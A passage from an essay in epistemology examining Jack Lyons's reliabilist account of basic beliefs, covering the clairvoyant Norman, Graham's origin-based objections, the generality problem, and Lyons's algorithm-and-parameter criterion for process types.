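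Lyons contrasts Norman with Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species whose members all develop clairvoyance much as humans develop vision. Nyrmoon's clairvoyance is primal, so his clairvoyant beliefs can be basic and justified. This seems right, and it suggests that the strangeness of clairvoyance is not why Norman's beliefs are unjustified.

### What would happen if any collection of parts were a system

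This answer would fail if any collection of parts counted as a system. Norman's new process presumably sends its results to the ordinary machinery that stores beliefs. The last few cells in that machinery have a normal history, take signals rather than beliefs as inputs, and have no conscious beliefs between their inputs and outputs. They would therefore be a primal system, and Norman's belief would be basic after all. Since some cells always come last, every other belief would be basic too, including the conclusion of a long chain of conscious reasoning.

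If we instead required every collection that produces a belief to be primal, no belief would be basic. The whole brain is one such collection, and it isn't opaque, because conscious beliefs often occur between its inputs and outputs.

Arbitrary combinations would also distort reliability. Suppose a person's vision produces 990 beliefs, 970 of them true, and wishful thinking produces 10, 2 of them true. Wishful thinking is right only 20 per cent of the time. But if we count the two as one system, 972 of its 1,000 beliefs are true, and each wishful belief comes from a system that is right about 97 per cent of the time.

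Lyons's unitariness condition excludes this combination if vision and wishful thinking can each work without the other. The last few cells are harder to exclude. They can't get from the president's signals to a belief by themselves, so they are not isolable with respect to that task. But they may be isolable with respect to the narrower task of storing a belief when a certain signal arrives. A perceptual system's task can't be narrowed in this way because it has to begin at the sense organs. Primal systems in general have no such requirement, so Lyons needs another rule for where their tasks begin, and it is not obvious what that rule should be. When someone remembers a fact, for example, the relevant task might begin when they first learned it or only when they tried to recall it.

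### Goldman on science and common sense

Alvin Goldman, who introduced this form of reliabilism in 1979, contributed to a 2011 symposium on the book in *Philosophical Studies*. In *Commentary on Jack Lyons's Perception and Basic Beliefs*, he objects that Lyons seems to move from scientific truths about cognitive systems to conclusions about how common sense represents perception and justification. The worry is natural, since people can judge that Norman's belief is unjustified without knowing any of that science.

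In his summary for the symposium, Lyons says that people already have a vague idea that perceptual beliefs come from perceptual systems, and that his theory makes this idea more precise. He also thinks science can correct our judgements about particular cases. If humans turned out to have a primal system that produced belief in God, or even one for clairvoyance, he would count the resulting beliefs as basic, whatever our intuitions.

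This is a reasonable position if the theory is about what justifies beliefs rather than how people decide whether a belief is justified. But it makes the clairvoyance case less secure. Lyons allows that philosophers might eventually drop the requirement of a normal history as unprincipled. Norman's belief fails only that requirement for being basic, so without it the belief would be basic, reliable and therefore justified. And if scientific findings can override our intuitions about clairvoyance, the intuition about Norman is weaker evidence against simple reliabilism.

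### Why a system's origins should matter

Graham agrees with Lyons about Norman and Nyrmoon, but thinks the difference between them has little to do with inference. He imagines a boy called Norbert, who believes that a surface is round. People don't normally need other beliefs to support a belief like this, but Norbert's comes from a reliable process that a mutation has just created, and he never gets any feedback on whether the belief is true. If Norman's belief is unjustified, Norbert's seems unjustified too. Graham concludes that the problem in both cases is about origins.

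His strongest case against Lyons is Norco, who has the same mutation as Norman but had it in his genes before birth. It lies dormant until Norman's mutation occurs, and from then on the two boys could be molecularly identical. Norco's clairvoyance is innate, so on Lyons's theory his beliefs are justified and Norman's are not. In his reply to critics, which Graham quotes, Lyons accepts such results. He thinks it makes no difference whether someone is the first of their line to have a system, as long as the system is primal.

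Lyons extends this even to Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a human being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He counts a trait as innate, roughly, if the creature's initial state determines it. Swampman begins life with all his systems, so they all count as innate, and his perceptual beliefs can be justified from the start.

Graham objects that Lyons never explains why being present at the start should matter. He suggests that origins matter instead because natural selection and learning both preserve a process partly for its good effects, so a process that they preserve for producing true beliefs is not reliable by accident. Barrett and Kurzban similarly use evolved purpose to identify modules, but Graham also includes learning. Norman, Norco and the newly formed Swampman all lack this kind of history.

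Graham's account explains more than Lyons's does, and it's hard to see why the date of a mutation should decide whether a belief is justified. The drawback is that Swampman would at first have no justified perceptual beliefs, although he could see as well as anyone. Both accounts also need a way to decide where a system ends. If a mutation added one connection to an otherwise normal visual system, we couldn't apply a condition on origins until we knew whether the resulting beliefs came from an old system with a new part or from a new system made mostly of old parts.

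### The generality problem

Even when a belief is clearly basic, a reliabilist still has to say how reliable the process that produced it was. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes someone who sees a maple tree through a window and believes that one is nearby. The process belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. These types differ in reliability. If 95 per cent of the person's visual beliefs are true but only 60 per cent of their beliefs about tree species are, the belief may seem justified under one description and unjustified under another. Reliabilists who choose the description that fits their intuitions have not explained why the belief is or isn't justified.

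The problem resembles that of gerrymandered components, except that the arbitrary groups are groups of processes rather than parts. In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Lyons proposes that two processes are of the same relevant type only if they use the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, so table look-up and repeated addition are different algorithms for multiplication. A *parameter* is a psychological variable that affects how an algorithm runs, according to some psychological law. Examples include attention, mood and the contrast of the image on the retina. The day of the week is not a parameter, because no psychological law relates it to how people see. The maple belief comes from something like the visual recognition of natural objects, with a particular image size, contrast and level of attention.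 The window matters only if the glass changes one of these variables.

### What the proposal implies about particular beliefs

Suppose somebody "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. Among pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the method gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. The person's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 comes from an algorithm that is right for one pair in a hundred, so the belief is unjustified. This seems correct, and it shows why Lyons doesn't classify processes by their contents. If he did, "multiplying 2 by 2" would be a process of its own, and it would be perfectly reliable.

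Lyons also uses the proposal to answer a 2014 objection from Chris Tucker. Tucker imagined a visual process that desires occasionally distort. Because the distortion is rare, the process as a whole is reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that seeing what one wants to see can justify a belief. Lyons replies that desire is a parameter. Vision under the influence of a strong desire is therefore a different process from ordinary vision, and probably a less reliable one.

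He does not conclude that beliefs and emotions always make perception worse. Suppose someone looks into the undergrowth 1,000 times and a snake is there 100 of those times. The figures below are invented.

| | Snakes noticed | False alarms | "Snake" beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Fear improves discrimination | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Fear lowers the threshold for seeing a snake | 80 | 90 | 47% |

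Fear makes the person notice 20 more snakes in each of the last two rows, but it makes the beliefs less reliable only in the last row. So even if beliefs and emotions affect perception, contrary to Fodor's view that perceptual systems are encapsulated, they don't necessarily make perceptual beliefs less justified.

More surprisingly, the criteria imply that one hallucination can justify a belief while another that looks just as real does not. If a scientist stimulated a person's sense organs exactly as a real dagger would, the process inside the person would be the same as in normal vision, and the belief in a dagger would be justified. Macbeth's dagger probably comes from his guilt and terror by a different and much less reliable process, so his belief is unjustified. This conclusion initially appalled Lyons so much that he considered abandoning the project. He came to accept it because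 many philosophers already agree that wishful seeing doesn't justify beliefs, even when the person is unaware of it.

### Whether the proposal still needs the three conditions

Lyons needs a limit on how finely algorithms can be divided. A function is a set of pairs of inputs and outputs, and any such set can be split into smaller ones. If every split produced a separate process, recognising dogs and recognising cats would be different processes, as would multiplying 7 by 8 and multiplying 7 by 9. In the extreme case, each process would produce a single belief, which would be justified if and only if it was true.

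He prevents this by using unitariness. Following his 2001 paper, he calls a function unitary with respect to a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it but no smaller part can compute any of it alone. He suggests that dog and cat recognition share an algorithm if no injury could destroy the mechanisms for one without destroying those for the other.

The proposal therefore depends on unitariness, and the word "alone" implies much of what isolability requires. It doesn't use specialisation, because it classifies processes rather than parts. It also doesn't replace the earlier theory of primal systems. That theory determines which beliefs need support from other beliefs, while the proposal uses algorithms and parameters to determine which process has to be reliable.

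Lyons's definition of unitariness is stricter than the reconstruction used in earlier sections. It excludes surplus parts without a separate requirement of minimality, but taken literally it excludes too much. The device's adder and loop together do not count as unitary, because the loop alone can return 0 for 3 × 0. Since the definition lets the smaller parts overlap, it also excludes a stored multiplication table along with the component that "displays sums or temperatures", even though Lyons treats looking up products in a table as a single algorithm.

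The same difficulty arises for recognising dogs and cats. If the brain stores a separate template for each animal, a small enough injury could remove the dog template and leave the cat template working. There would then be two algorithms by the strict definition. If the brain stores both animals in the same connections, as many artificial networks do, there may be only one. Lyons can't avoid this by saying that any shared part makes two algorithms one, because he accepts that people probably recognise faces and other objects by different processes, even though these seem to share early vision. He could treat unitariness as a matter of degree, but he claims that his theory identifies exactly one relevant process type for every belief.
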